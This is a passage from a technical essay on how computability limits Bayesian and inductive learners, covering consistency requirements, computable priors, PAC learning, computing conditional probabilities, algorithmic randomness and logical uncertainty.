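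The inconsistent learner avoids this trap because it keeps the same conjecture whatever 0s and 1s come next. *Inductive Inference*, a collection of machine-checked proofs, confirms that consistent learners can solve strictly fewer problems than learners in general.

Requiring consistency handicaps computable learners only when they must settle on one program. *Behaviorally Correct Learning from Informants* (2025) studies learners that may keep changing their conjecture forever, as long as every conjecture is correct from some point on. Under that standard, requiring consistency doesn't reduce what computable learners can learn in our setting. The learner can replace each conjecture with a program that prints the observed data from memory and then continues as the original conjecture would. If the original is correct, so is the replacement. But the stored data grows with each observation,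 so the learner outputs a new program each time.

### A price for Bayesianism

Conditionalisation ensures consistency, because a hypothesis that contradicts the data gets probability zero. A Bayesian who must name a single hypothesis would naturally choose the most probable one. This makes her a learner by enumeration, with candidates listed in order of prior probability. Belot attributes this point to Cory Juhl.

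Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988), in *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*, describe a problem that some uncomputable Bayesian and some computable non-Bayesian can solve, but no computable Bayesian can. They define a Bayesian as a learner that changes hypotheses by conditionalising on the accumulated evidence and calculating each hypothesis's new probability from Bayes's theorem. Some computable learner does behave as a Bayesian on this problem but fails to solve it, so the result doesn't depend on machines being unable to carry out the Bayesian strategy at all.

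Their setting is more elaborate than the one here, but the last-number problem shows how a result of this shape can arise:

- An ideal Bayesian gives every sequence in the problem a positive probability and always names a program for the most probable one left. The data eventually refute every false rival ranked above the truth.
- The computable learner that names the most recent number above 1 also succeeds, but it isn't Bayesian, because it often names hypotheses that the data have refuted.
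- A computable learner can follow the Bayesian rule with a prior that considers only sequences ending in endless 0s. It then misses most of the sequences in the problem.
- A computable Bayesian who solved the problem would have to name a consistent hypothesis after every string, and the previous argument shows that no computable learner can do this and still solve the problem.

Juhl (1993), in *Bayesianism and Reliable Scientific Inquiry*, similarly proved that for any solvable problem of a general type, some prior makes an ideal Bayesian succeed, but that the same is not true of reasoners with limited computation.

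Bayesianism is harmless for ideal learners only under assumptions about where the data come from. *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) reports that if any predictor's error vanishes on every source in a given set, so does the error of some Bayesian predictor, regardless of how hard either is to compute. But the paper also considers data from sources outside the set, where the aim is to predict nearly as well as the set's best member. In some such cases, every Bayesian predictor does far worse than another method could.

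### Testing a theory without deriving its predictions

Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, showed that a computer can test some theories whose predictions it cannot derive. It cannot test these theories in the obvious way, by deriving the next prediction and comparing it with the next observation.

They say that a method *refutes a theory with certainty* if, whatever the data, it eventually rejects the theory when the theory is false and never rejects it when the theory is true. A much simpler example than theirs shows how a method can do this without deriving the theory's predictions. Suppose the theory predicts one number for each program: 0 if the program never halts, and otherwise the number of steps it takes to halt. No algorithm can derive all these predictions, because it would solve the halting problem.

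A computer can still test the theory. Suppose program 3 halts after exactly 5,000 steps. If the observed number is 70, the computer runs the program for 70 steps, finds that it hasn't halted, and rejects the theory. If the observed number is 0, the computer leaves the program running while more data arrive and rejects the theory when the program halts. If all the observations match the theory, the computer never rejects it.

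The computer may therefore keep a refuted theory for a while, and no computable method can avoid this delay. Suppose a computable method rejected the theory as soon as the data contradicted it, and did not go on rejecting it forever when it was true. We could then find the theory's prediction for any program by giving the method longer and longer strings of data until it accepted the theory on one that included that program's entry. That string would have to agree with the theory, so we could read the prediction off it. But this is impossible, because no algorithm can derive the theory's predictions.

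A Bayesian who conditionalises must reject a theory as soon as the evidence contradicts it. If her probabilities were computable and her probability for a true theory approached 1, we could use her probabilities to compute the theory's predictions in the same way. So no computable Bayesian can be sure of converging to the truth about this theory, although a simple computer program can refute it with certainty.

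Kelly and Schulte's theory makes predictions that no formula of arithmetic can define, so computing them is far harder than solving the halting problem. Each observation is a pair of numbers. In outline, the first number encodes whether a certain statement of arithmetic is true, and the second helps a computer check this claim against other observations. For example, if an observation implies that some number has a certain property, the computer can look up the observation about a particular number that is supposed to have it. That observation may not have arrived yet, so the method sometimes needs future observations to discover that past ones have already contradicted the theory.

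Bayesians with more than computable power also fail on this theory. A halting oracle wouldn't help them, nor would an oracle that solves the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle, nor would any finite number of further steps up. For another theory, Kelly and Schulte extend the result to an even larger class of idealised Bayesians. The Bayesian's handicap comes from having to notice every contradiction immediately. It can't simply be a shortage of computing power, because a computable method with much less power succeeds.

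The result requires infinitely many possible observations at each stage. Kelly and Schulte prove that if there are only finitely many, and the theory makes a definite prediction for each stage, any theory that a computer can refute with certainty also has computable predictions. In the halting example, if each observation could only be "halts" or "never halts", a computer would never detect a false report that a program halts, because the report wouldn't include a number of steps to check. The result is therefore less relevant to experiments in which an instrument has a fixed number of possible readings.

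### Computable Bayesians who are barely confident

Belot seems to reach the opposite conclusion. For every extrapolator, total or partial, he constructs a computable prior that favours the same next bit whenever the extrapolator makes a guess. The prior's forecast for the next bit starts at one half, and we run the extrapolator on the data so far. If it guesses after k steps, we move the forecast towards its guess by 10⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, so a guess of 0 after three steps gives 0 a probability of 0.5001. If it never guesses, the forecast stays at one half.

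This forecast is computable even though we may never learn whether the extrapolator will answer. To calculate the forecast to within a millionth, we only need to run the extrapolator for a few steps, since any later answer would change it by less than that. So a computable Bayesian can learn every self-describing sequence, meaning that from some point on she always gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. Belot calls this *diffident* learning, as opposed to *confident* learning, in which that probability approaches 1.

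The Bayesian favours the right bit every time, but her total loss is almost the same as that of someone who learns nothing. Under the scoring rule that measures the mixture's regret, giving the right bit a probability of 0.5001 results in a loss of 0.9997 points, compared with one point for the fair-coin prior.

A better choice of prior can't remove this difficulty. Belot proves that a computable prior can confidently learn every sequence in a learning problem only if some program can list a set of sequences that includes them all. The self-describing sequences don't meet this condition. Any computable prior that diffidently learns them all must, on some of them, return infinitely often to forecasts within 0.01 of one half, or within any other margin we choose.

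To see why, suppose that on each of these sequences the forecasts eventually stayed outside that margin. We could then choose a threshold slightly above one half that the prior's forecasts never equal, and guess 0 whenever the forecast of a 0 is above it. This comparison would always finish, so we would have a total extrapolator for the self-describing sequences, which we already know doesn't exist. The Bayesian's forecasts have to come arbitrarily close to one half because the extrapolator she imitates may run forever without producing a guess.

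### Knowledge that a prior must leave out

A reasoner who knows that her data follow some computable pattern would normally give that fact probability 1. Belot shows that if she does, and her prior is computable, she can't learn every self-describing sequence, even diffidently.

His proof uses a version of the game in which two players take turns extending a string. If the reasoner gives all her probability to computable sequences, and some of it to every finite string, then every string begins a sequence that she gives positive probability. She will eventually predict that sequence correctly. The second player can therefore always find an extension after which she favours one bit, and then add the other bit. This strategy makes her wrong infinitely often, and a program can carry it out.

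If she could learn every self-describing sequence, this strategy would always prevent the game from producing one. But no computable strategy can do this, because the first player can respond by playing k 0s and a 1 on every turn, and by the recursion theorem, some k makes the resulting sequence self-describing. So she fails to learn some self-describing sequence.

A computable Bayesian who knows that the data is computable has to choose between using that knowledge and being able to learn everything that other computable learners can. With the diffident prior, she can learn the self-describing sequences, but she has to give some probability to the data being uncomputable. An ideal Bayesian doesn't face this choice, because she can spread all her probability over the computable sequences and still learn every one of them confidently.

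These results are compatible with the 1988 result because the tasks are different. Osherson, Stob and Weinstein's Bayesian has to find the right hypothesis by comparing probabilities after seeing the data, whereas Belot's diffident Bayesian only has to favour the right next bit. Her forecasts never rise above 0.51, so every sequence has probability zero under her prior and after any finite amount of data. She can therefore predict a sequence without ever having a most probable hypothesis about what it is.

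### Learning from random examples

Computability also makes a difference in statistical learning theory. The learner receives examples from an unknown random source, each a number labelled 0 or 1, and must output a hypothesis that labels every number. A class of hypotheses is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if, for any margins ε and δ, there is a sample size, the same for every source, that gives the learner a probability of at least 1 − δ of outputting a hypothesis whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class.

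According to a classical theorem, an ideal learner can do this exactly when the class has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of numbers that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. The learner can then use *empirical risk minimisation*, which is choosing from the class a hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples.

*On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) describes a class of hypotheses that Sushant Agarwal and colleagues used in 2020 to show what changes when the learner must be computable. Hypothesis i labels the number 2i with a 1, labels 2i + 1 with a 1 if program i halts when given its own number, and labels everything else with a 0. The class has VC dimension 1, so an ideal learner can learn it.

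A computable learner can't do so if it must choose its hypothesis from the class. If it could, we could give it a large enough sample in which every example is the number 2i with the label 1. Only hypothesis i labels 2i correctly, so the learner would have to output that hypothesis. We could then find out whether program i halts by checking how the hypothesis labels 2i + 1.

The rule that a learner must choose its hypothesis from the class does not handicap an ideal learner, because empirical risk minimisation already obeys it. But a computable learner can succeed on this class only by breaking the rule. If it may choose any hypothesis that labels at most two numbers with a 1, it no longer has to determine whether program i halts.

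Breaking the rule doesn't always help. Agarwal and colleagues also defined a class in which hypothesis s labels a program's number 1 if that program halts on its own number within s steps. They conjectured that no computable learner could learn this class, even by going outside it, and Sterkenburg proved this. If a computable learner succeeded, we could use it to compute, for any large enough set of programs, a pattern of labels that no hypothesis in the class gives them. But a version of the recursion theorem yields a set of programs that each compute the pattern for that set and halt on their own number exactly when their label in it is 1. Some hypothesis in the class then gives them that pattern, which is a contradiction.

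Empirical risk minimisation handicaps computable learners less than the Bayesian rules do. Sterkenburg considers computable learners that choose from the class and can calculate how many examples they need. He proves that whenever such a learner exists, some algorithm can carry out empirical risk minimisation for that class. The algorithm treats the given examples as the whole source, runs the learner on every possible sample of sufficient size from it, and keeps the output that makes the fewest mistakes. Requiring computability reduces the number of problems these learners can solve, but requiring empirical risk minimisation as well doesn't reduce it further.

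### Are the problems contrived?

A Bayesian might reply that data from nature don't contain program numbers. Kelly and Schulte raise this worry about their own example, asking whether any hypothesis of genuine scientific interest has the same properties. They don't claim to have found one.

Belot has a good answer for learning by enumeration, a partial extrapolator due to Karlis Podnieks that uses no coding trick. After n bits, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n in parallel until one reproduces the data and gives a next bit, which it then guesses. If program N generates the sequence, the extrapolator always answers once it has seen 2ᴺ bits. Each program can cause at most one wrong guess, because it then no longer matches the data. The extrapolator therefore fails at most 2ᴺ + log₂ n times in the first n bits. For a sequence from program 10, that is at most about 1,044 failures in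 the first million bits, or roughly 0.1 per cent.

So this extrapolator's failure rate approaches zero on every computable sequence. This doesn't conflict with Putnam's argument, because a program trying to build the extrapolator's diagonal sequence could get stuck waiting for a guess. By contrast, no learner by enumeration can keep its failure rate below one half on every computable sequence. Such a large gap can't be due to a coding trick, but it does depend on counting a guess that never comes as just one failure. Someone who waited for each guess before going on might wait forever.

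Wiehagen and Zeugmann (1995) show in *Learning and Consistency* that demanding consistency can make a problem unsolvable or rule out any efficient solution. They also give an example closer to practice, which they call a natural learning problem, and prove that an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time only if its hypotheses may contradict the data. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) This result concerns speed, not computability, but it answers the suspicion that the consistency rule causes trouble only in problems designed to defeat it. That suspicion is more justified for the 1988 problem and for Kelly and Schulte's theory.

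### Is reliability part of rationality?

Bayesians can also reply that failures with probability zero don't matter. Kelly and Schulte acknowledge that every Bayesian gives probability 1 to converging on the truth about the theory in their example. They leave readers to decide whether it is too strict to require success on every data sequence or too lenient to require it only with probability 1. But they point out that a computable method meets the strict requirement in this case. The Bayesian therefore can't object that the requirement is impossible to meet. Her certainty of success also comes from her own prior, and a computable prior gives probability zero to every uncomputable sequence, including the one the theory predicts.

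Juhl suggests in *Objectively reliable subjective probabilities* that where some method would succeed, we ought to adopt a prior that also succeeds. An ideal reasoner can follow this advice on a broad range of problems. But his 1993 result implies that a reasoner with limited computation sometimes can't, because no prior available to her would succeed even though another method would.

A Bayesian can instead deny that rationality has anything to do with reliability. On this view, coherence and conditionalisation are rules for how a person's opinions should fit together, and someone can follow them while learning nothing, as the fair-coin prior shows. The results about computable learners then show how following the rules may make such learners less reliable, but whether this counts against the rules as norms is a separate question.

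This position is consistent, but those who hold it must give up a familiar argument for Bayesianism. Belot quotes Savage's claim that a person who observes plenty of relevant data is almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth. If reliability doesn't matter to rationality, Savage's claim can't be a reason to be a Bayesian. If it does matter, a computable Bayesian needs to show that she herself is reliable, and she can't do that by citing what an ideal Bayesian would eventually learn.

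## Can a computable reasoner hold and update probabilities as Bayesians require?

The failures in the previous section concern what computable Bayesians can learn. A more basic question is whether a computable reasoner can follow the Bayesian rules at all. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild keeps ordinary probability theory but requires that an algorithm could work out the reasoner's opinions. He then asks whether she can still have coherent probabilities and update them by conditionalisation. He points out that most probability distributions that statisticians use are already computable, so the requirement mainly excludes odd cases. Theorems that don't have to cover those cases can be stronger.

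A reasoner who predicts bits one at a time can hold and update probabilities as Bayesians require, because a computable prior yields computable forecasts. Difficulties arise with events that depend on infinitely many bits and with measurements of unlimited precision.

### How an algorithm handles real numbers

*Computable analysis* studies which operations on real numbers an algorithm can carry out. Because a machine can't read infinitely many digits before it answers, it reads an endless stream of ever closer approximations to the input and writes a stream of approximations to the output. It may not change anything it has written, since otherwise nobody could rely on any part of the output.

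Each piece of output therefore depends on only a finite part of the input, and any other input that shares that part produces the same piece. This makes every computable function continuous, meaning that a small enough change to the input changes the output as little as we like.

No machine can compute the function that gives 1 for numbers that are at least 0 and 0 for negative numbers. If the input is exactly 0, every approximation the machine reads is also compatible with a slightly negative number, so it can never rule out either answer. But if the input is drawn from a bell curve, it is exactly 0 with probability 0, so a machine can answer correctly with probability 1. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, therefore require success only with probability 1. A *random variable* is a rule that turns an endless sequence of fair coin tosses into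 an outcome, and it is computable if a machine can carry out the rule on a set of sequences that has probability 1.

This tolerance matters even in simple cases. A machine can use a fair coin to produce an event with probability 1/3 by comparing each toss, recorded as 0 or 1, with the corresponding binary digit of 1/3 = 0.010101…. It stops at the first toss that differs from its digit, and the event occurs if that toss is a 0. This takes two tosses on average, but the machine never stops if the tosses come out as 010101…. A machine that stopped on every sequence would need at most some fixed number n of tosses, so it could produce only probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ⁿ.

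A probability distribution is computable exactly when a machine given fair coin tosses can sample from it in this way. For sequences of bits, this matches the definition of a computable prior.

### A fair lottery over all the whole numbers

Every Bayesian requires *finite additivity*, which means that if two events can't both occur, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. *Countable additivity* extends this to an endless list of mutually exclusive events. De Finetti rejected the extension because it rules out a lottery in which every whole number has the same chance of winning. The chances would have to sum to 1, but they sum to 0 if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive. Finite additivity alone allows the lottery, with probability 0 for each number and 1 for the whole set.

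The choice between finite and countable additivity affects convergence. Under finite additivity, someone can give every finite string the probability it would have if a fair coin produced it, and also give probability 1 to the event that the data end in endless 0s. Every finite string could continue with endless 0s, so no data can change this belief, yet she will always give the next digit a probability of one half of being 0. Countable additivity rules out such opinions, and the usual convergence theorems rely on it.

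Lopez-Wild proves that no computable probability measure on a countably generated collection of events (one that we can build from a list of basic events) is merely finitely additive. His proof combines the fact that computable functions are continuous with the fact that countably additive probabilities are continuous in the sense that if the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … keep growing and together make up A, then P(Aₙ) approaches P(A). A merely finitely additive probability violates this condition for some sequence of events. In the lottery, the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, … all have probability 0, but together they make up the set of all numbers, which has probability 1.

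Suppose a machine is meant to compute the lottery's probabilities, and it reads whether 1 is a member of a set, then whether 2 is, and so on. If every answer is yes, it must eventually write an estimate close to 1, perhaps after a thousand answers. But the set {1, 2, …, 1000} starts with the same thousand answers and has probability 0, so the machine gives the wrong estimate for that set.

This argument depends on how the machine learns about a set. Suppose the only sets are the finite ones and those that leave out finitely many numbers. Each then has a finite description, such as "only 2 and 5" or "everything except 2 and 5". A program can read the description and output 0 if the set is finite and 1 if it is not. This is de Finetti's lottery, which is computable here even though it is finitely but not countably additive.

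Lopez-Wild intends his theorem to cover this collection too. He describes a set to the machine by listing simpler sets that are its subsets or supersets. His proof assumes that if the union of a growing series of sets contains a simpler set, the sets in the series eventually contain it. But none of the sets {1, 2, …, n} contains the set "everything except 1", although their union, the set of all numbers, does. The theorem therefore seems to need the further assumption that the machine learns about a set one member at a time.

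Even with this assumption, the result bears on the old dispute. De Finetti's opponents had to argue that his lottery was unreasonable, whereas Lopez-Wild gives a reason to think that nobody could hold all the opinions it requires. He adds that the existence proofs for such probabilities don't construct them. Michael Nielsen has shown that de Finetti's own existence theorem is equivalent to the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard example of a non-constructive result. Lopez-Wild concludes that mere finite additivity can't be a norm for bounded reasoners. A follower of de Finetti can reply that a person needs opinions only about the sets she can describe, and she can still hold the lottery's probabilities for many of those.

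### Updating on an exact measurement

Conditioning a computable prior on a finite string is computable whenever the string has positive probability, because a machine can calculate that probability precisely enough to divide by it.

When the evidence is an exact real number, such as a length or temperature, its probability is usually zero, so the formula for conditional probability would require dividing zero by zero. Kolmogorov's standard theory defines conditional probabilities for such cases but gives no general method for calculating them.

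Suppose we flip a coin to decide how to choose a number between 0 and 1. On heads, we take a fraction from a fixed list of all the fractions in that range, with probability 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, and so on. On tails, we choose uniformly from all the real numbers in the range. A machine can sample from this process. After learning the exact number, a Bayesian should be certain of heads if it is a fraction and of tails if it isn't. But any finite run of digits is compatible with both, so the Bayesian's new probability is discontinuous everywhere as a function of the number, and no machine can calculate it. Ackerman and colleagues report that the 1988 problem of Osherson, Stob and Weinstein has the same discontinuity in the correct probabilities for the hypotheses given the whole data sequence.

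One might blame the sudden jumps between 0 and 1. Ackerman and colleagues' main example therefore avoids them. It encodes the halting problem in the revised probabilities, because each program that halts biases the digit generated at the step where it halts:

1. Choose a program number N at random, where the number n has probability (4/5) × 5⁻ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2, and so on.
2. Generate the binary digits of a number X one at a time. To choose the kth digit, run program N for k steps.
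3. If the program halts at exactly step k, choose the digit with a biased coin that gives a 0 with probability 2/3. Otherwise, use a fair coin.

A machine can do all this, since it never has to find out whether a program will halt later. An observer who sees X but not N should then revise her probability for each program number by multiplying it by a factor and rescaling:

| What program n does | Factor for N = n |
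|---|---|
| never halts | 1 |
| halts at step k, and the kth digit is 0 | 4/3 |
| halts at step k, and the kth digit is 1 | 2/3 |

Suppose an algorithm could calculate these revised probabilities with probability 1. Choose a program r that obviously runs for ever. The odds of program n against r stay the same if n also runs for ever, and change by a factor of 4/3 or 2/3 if n halts. We could therefore find out whether n halts by estimating this factor to within 0.1. The algorithm would produce such an estimate after reading finitely many digits of data, so we could try different opening strings until one produced an answer. That answer must be right, because the string has positive probability and the algorithm is wrong with probability zero. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such algorithm exists. Ackerman and colleagues prove the stronger result that no algorithm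 can succeed on any set of data with probability above 5/6.

An observer who has seen only the first thousand digits can update correctly by running programs for a thousand steps. As she sees more digits, her probabilities converge, with probability 1, to the ones she would have if she knew X exactly. Those exact probabilities are limit-computable, but she can't calculate how far hers are from them, because a program that hasn't halted after a thousand steps may halt at the next one. The result therefore doesn't prevent a Bayesian from conditioning on finite data, but it shows that she may be unable to calculate how many digits of a measurement she needs.

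The revised probabilities in this example vary continuously with X, except on a set of values with probability zero, so jumps do not explain why they are uncomputable. A smoothed version has no such exceptions and is still uncomputable. *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) gives a simpler example, in which the correct updated distribution is uniform between α and 1, where α is an uncomputable number that a program can approximate from below.

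These results also rule out a universal method for Bayesian calculation. In *probabilistic programming*, a user writes a program that generates random outcomes, and the system calculates conditional probabilities from it. Ackerman and colleagues show that no system can do this for every computable distribution. For any program that outputs only true statements about conditional distributions, they can rewrite the description of a given distribution so that the program outputs nothing informative about it.

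### Why noise helps

Real instruments make errors, and suitable errors make the calculation possible again. Suppose that a reading x is the sum of the true value U and a random error, and that the error is independent of everything else the reasoner is interested in. Suppose also that its distribution has a bounded, computable density g (the curve showing how likely errors of each size are). Then

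P(A | x) = (average of g(x − U), counting only cases where A holds) / (average of g(x − U) over all cases).

A machine can calculate both averages to any precision, so it can also calculate the conditional probability. Ackerman and colleagues note that the error's density is also computable if its distribution is computable and smooth enough.

In the halting example, errors of about one part in a thousand obscure the digits of X from about the tenth onwards. Whether a program halts at step 5,000 then makes almost no difference to the reading, so the machine can calculate a good estimate without finding out.

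As the error shrinks, the answers approach those for an exact measurement, but no algorithm can calculate how small the error must be for a given accuracy. We therefore can't use the noisy calculation to approximate the exact one to a given accuracy. It solves a different problem, which is usually the one scientists face. Other kinds of structure in the data can also make conditioning computable, for example when the order of the data makes no difference to their probabilities.

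### On which data does a computable Bayesian converge?

A standard theorem of Paul Lévy implies that, as the data grow, a Bayesian's expected value for any quantity with a finite average converges to its true value with probability 1. The theorem doesn't identify the sequences on which she fails to converge, and Belot has complained that we learn little from it about when and where failure happens. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, identify those sequences exactly for computable priors and a broad class of quantities.

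Their answer uses a notion of randomness due to Claus-Peter Schnorr. Let ν be a computable prior. A *Schnorr test* f gives each infinite sequence ω a score between 0 and infinity, where a machine that reads ω can approximate the score from below and the average score under ν is a computable number. The sequence ω is *Schnorr random* for ν if every Schnorr test gives it a finite score. Martin-Löf randomness has the same definition except that the average score need only be finite. This allows more tests, so fewer sequences get a finite score from every test.

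For a fair coin, one Schnorr test counts the 1s before the first 0. Its average score is 1, but the sequence of all 1s scores infinity, so that sequence is not random for the coin. The same sequence is random for Ada's original prior, which gave it a probability of one half. No Schnorr test for her prior can give it an infinite score, because the test's average would then be infinite. In general, a computable sequence is Schnorr random for a computable prior exactly when the prior gives it positive probability.

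The theorem also uses a weaker requirement, *Kurtz randomness*. A sequence is Kurtz random for ν if it belongs to every event of probability 1 that a program could confirm from a finite amount of data whenever it occurs. Let ωₙ again be the first n bits of ω. For sequences of bits, the theorem is:

ω is Schnorr random for ν if and only if ω is Kurtz random for ν and, for every Schnorr test f, the expected value of f given ωₙ converges to f(ω), which is finite.

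Here the tests are the quantities the reasoner is trying to estimate. They include events that a program can confirm when they occur and whose probabilities are computable. We score such an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

Dora, who uses Laplace's rule, learns to predict an endless sequence of 1s even though the sequence isn't random for her prior. But she also starts out certain that a 0 will eventually appear, and no number of 1s can change her mind, so she never learns that no 0 will appear.

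Huttegger and colleagues reply to Belot that the failures are not arbitrary, because they occur on exactly the sequences that computable tests can identify as atypical by the reasoner's own lights. In a preprint for philosophers, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando use such results against several sceptical arguments about convergence. The reply answers the complaint that nobody can say where a Bayesian fails, but her own prior still determines which sequences count as typical. Every computable predictor's diagonal sequence has probability zero under that predictor's prior, so it counts as atypical however simple it is. For Dora, even 010101… is atypical, and a critic who doubts her prior has no reason to agree.

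Belot's other objection was that failure may be typical in the topological sense. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) finds that convergence is typical in that sense for several classes of problems, but that in sufficiently complex classes it is not typical for every problem.

### Rates of convergence and agreement

The 2024 paper also studies how fast a reasoner converges. A *rate* gives, for any margin of error, a number of bits after which her estimate stays within that margin. For each Schnorr random sequence and each Schnorr test, some program that can read the sequence calculates a rate. If every function computable from the random sequence eventually stays below some computable function, a program can calculate a rate without reading any data.

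Huttegger and colleagues take this as evidence that randomness is compatible with effective ways of determining how close we are to the truth. The evidence is limited, because a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability zero. Whether a computable rate always exists for the remaining random sequences is an open question. Even where one exists, the theorem doesn't give the reasoner a way to find the program that calculates it.

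They also consider a wider class of quantities, based on Martin-Löf tests. They prove that in some settings, on every sequence where the reasoner converges for all these quantities, at least one of them has no computable rate of convergence. The proof encodes the halting problem, and they compare this to the role of computability in Gödel's incompleteness theorems. A computable Bayesian can therefore be sure of approaching the truth about such a quantity but have no computable guarantee of how close she is.

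Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) extend the approach to statistical consistency. A reasoner is consistent in this sense if its probabilities concentrate around the true value of a parameter, such as a coin's bias. Bayesians can often be consistent whatever the true value is, provided that finitely many numbers describe each possible source of the data. David Freedman showed that failure can be topologically typical when infinitely many numbers are needed.

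Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* uses randomness to give a new condition for agreement. If two computable Bayesians agree about which sequences are random, their opinions merge with probability 1, even if their priors differ greatly in other ways. She interprets this agreement about randomness as a shared view of which overall regularities to expect, since random sequences must obey statistical laws such as stable long-run frequencies. Dora and Emil lack this shared view, because 010101… is random for his prior and not for hers. The condition doesn't remove Neth's dilemma, but it clarifies what two computable reasoners must already share to rely on merging.

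### What remains idealised

Lopez-Wild ignores limits on time and memory so that his negative results cover every computable reasoner. He also notes that nobody has yet proved computable versions of the betting and accuracy arguments for having coherent probabilities, or worked out which rule should replace conditionalisation when it is uncomputable.

Even where conditioning is computable, it may be impractically slow. Cryptographers use *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but which they believe are practically impossible to reverse. Suppose someone chooses a random string of 300 bits and announces the result of applying such a function to it. A Bayesian should rule out every string that gives a different result and spread her probability evenly over the rest. With unlimited time, a computable reasoner can do this by trying all 2³⁰⁰ strings, or about 10⁹⁰. Ackerman and colleagues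 point out that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even sampling from the updated distribution is hard. Even if only one string fits the announced result, a reasoner with limited time who knows both the function and the result could still have no idea which string it is.

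## What becomes of the ideal when logical facts are themselves uncertain?

Someone who knows the one-way function and the announced result has all the evidence she needs to identify the string and lacks only the calculation. Mathematicians are often in this position. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall being tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, and ask how much the proof should have raised it. The probability axioms give no answer, because nobody who obeys them can be unsure of a logical fact.

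### Nothing left to calculate

If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who accepts those axioms must accept that 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A statement can't be more probable than something it implies, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, she must be equally sure that it isn't. Proof and calculation are therefore useless to an ideal reasoner, since she is already certain of anything they could establish.

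The betting argument for coherence, which rests on the premise that a reasoner should never accept a guaranteed loss, has the same consequence. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can inflict such a loss on anyone who hasn't. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that the standard is implausibly strong, because only a logically omniscient person could meet it.

A computable reasoner can't meet it even with unlimited time. Suppose an algorithm could calculate a coherent probability for every sentence of arithmetic, to any precision, and gave every theorem probability 1. Coherence would then give probability 0 to every refutable sentence (one whose negation is a theorem). This leads to a contradiction:

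1. Calculate each sentence's probability to within 1/4, and answer "yes" if the estimate is above one half and "no" otherwise. This procedure always finishes. It answers "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program p and applies the procedure to the sentence "p outputs 1 when given its own text". If the answer is "yes", D outputs 0. If the answer is "no", D outputs 1.
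3. Run D on its own text. If the procedure answers "yes" to the sentence about D, then D outputs 0. The axioms of arithmetic can prove the result of any finished calculation, so the sentence is refutable and the answer should have been "no".
4. If the procedure answers "no", then D outputs 1. The sentence is then a theorem, and the answer should have been "yes".

So no such algorithm exists if arithmetic is consistent. The argument doesn't depend on the probabilities of sentences that are neither provable nor refutable, so no choice of those probabilities would help.

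A reasoner who may change her mind can easily become certain of every theorem eventually. She can give every sentence probability 0, search for proofs, and raise a sentence's probability to 1 when she proves it. But until she proves or disproves the twin prime conjecture, she gives probability 0 to both the conjecture and its negation. Reaching the right answer eventually is therefore a weak requirement, and a useful theory must also cover the probabilities she assigns before she finds a proof.

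### Four philosophical repairs

In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed that a sentence is possible for a person until she knows it is false, and that she doesn't automatically know everything that follows from what she knows. Her probabilities need to be coherent only over what is possible in this sense, so until she calculates the digit, she can give the digit claim a probability of 1/10, but she can also give it 9/10. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, relaxing the probability axioms until someone finds a proof doesn't determine which probabilities to hold before then.

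In 1983, Daniel Garber addressed a puzzle raised by Clark Glymour. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. A Bayesian who is already certain of some evidence can't raise her probability for a theory by conditionalising on it, yet physicists treated the anomaly as strong support. Garber suggested that they had learned that the theory entails the anomaly. He treated "the theory entails the evidence" as a basic sentence that a reasoner can doubt, and required only that if this sentence and the theory are both true, the evidence is too. Learning of the entailment can then raise the theory's probability, though nothing guarantees that it will. Garber's reasoner must still recognise every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", however long the checking would take.

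Haim Gaifman (2004) assigned probabilities only to a limited set of sentences and required them to be coherent only relative to the deductions available to the reasoner. Her probabilities may have to change when she considers new sentences or completes another deduction. This approach fits how people reason, but it gives up the idea of a single probability distribution over all of arithmetic.

Richard Pettigrew has built on Hacking's idea to develop a form of Bayesianism that permits logical ignorance. It includes rules for learning logical facts and an account of when ignorance is irrational. He still holds that reasoners with unlimited computation and storage should be logically omniscient. Like Hacking, he needs something beyond coherence to explain why 1/10 is a better guess about the digit than 9/10.

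### A Solomonoff-style method that fails

The obvious reason to prefer 1/10 is that about a tenth of the digits of π calculated so far are 7s. Solomonoff's universal prior suggests a general way to use such records, by favouring short programs that have been right so far. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, adapted this idea to predicting the outputs of a slow program before there is time to calculate them. His method calculates the first few outputs, then draws programs at random, with short ones more likely, until it finds one that quickly reproduces all of them. It uses that program's prediction as its own. The programs can make random choices, so the method's forecast is the probability that a program chosen in this way outputs a 1.

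In a second post, Garrabrant described a sequence on which the method goes wrong. Suppose that f(n) is always 0 or 1 and takes 2ⁿ steps to calculate. To anyone with less time, its values look like tosses of a coin that lands 1 with probability 1/3. The slow program's output is as follows:

- Bit 2k is f(2k).
- Bit 2k + 1 is 1 if f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) differ, and 0 if they are the same.

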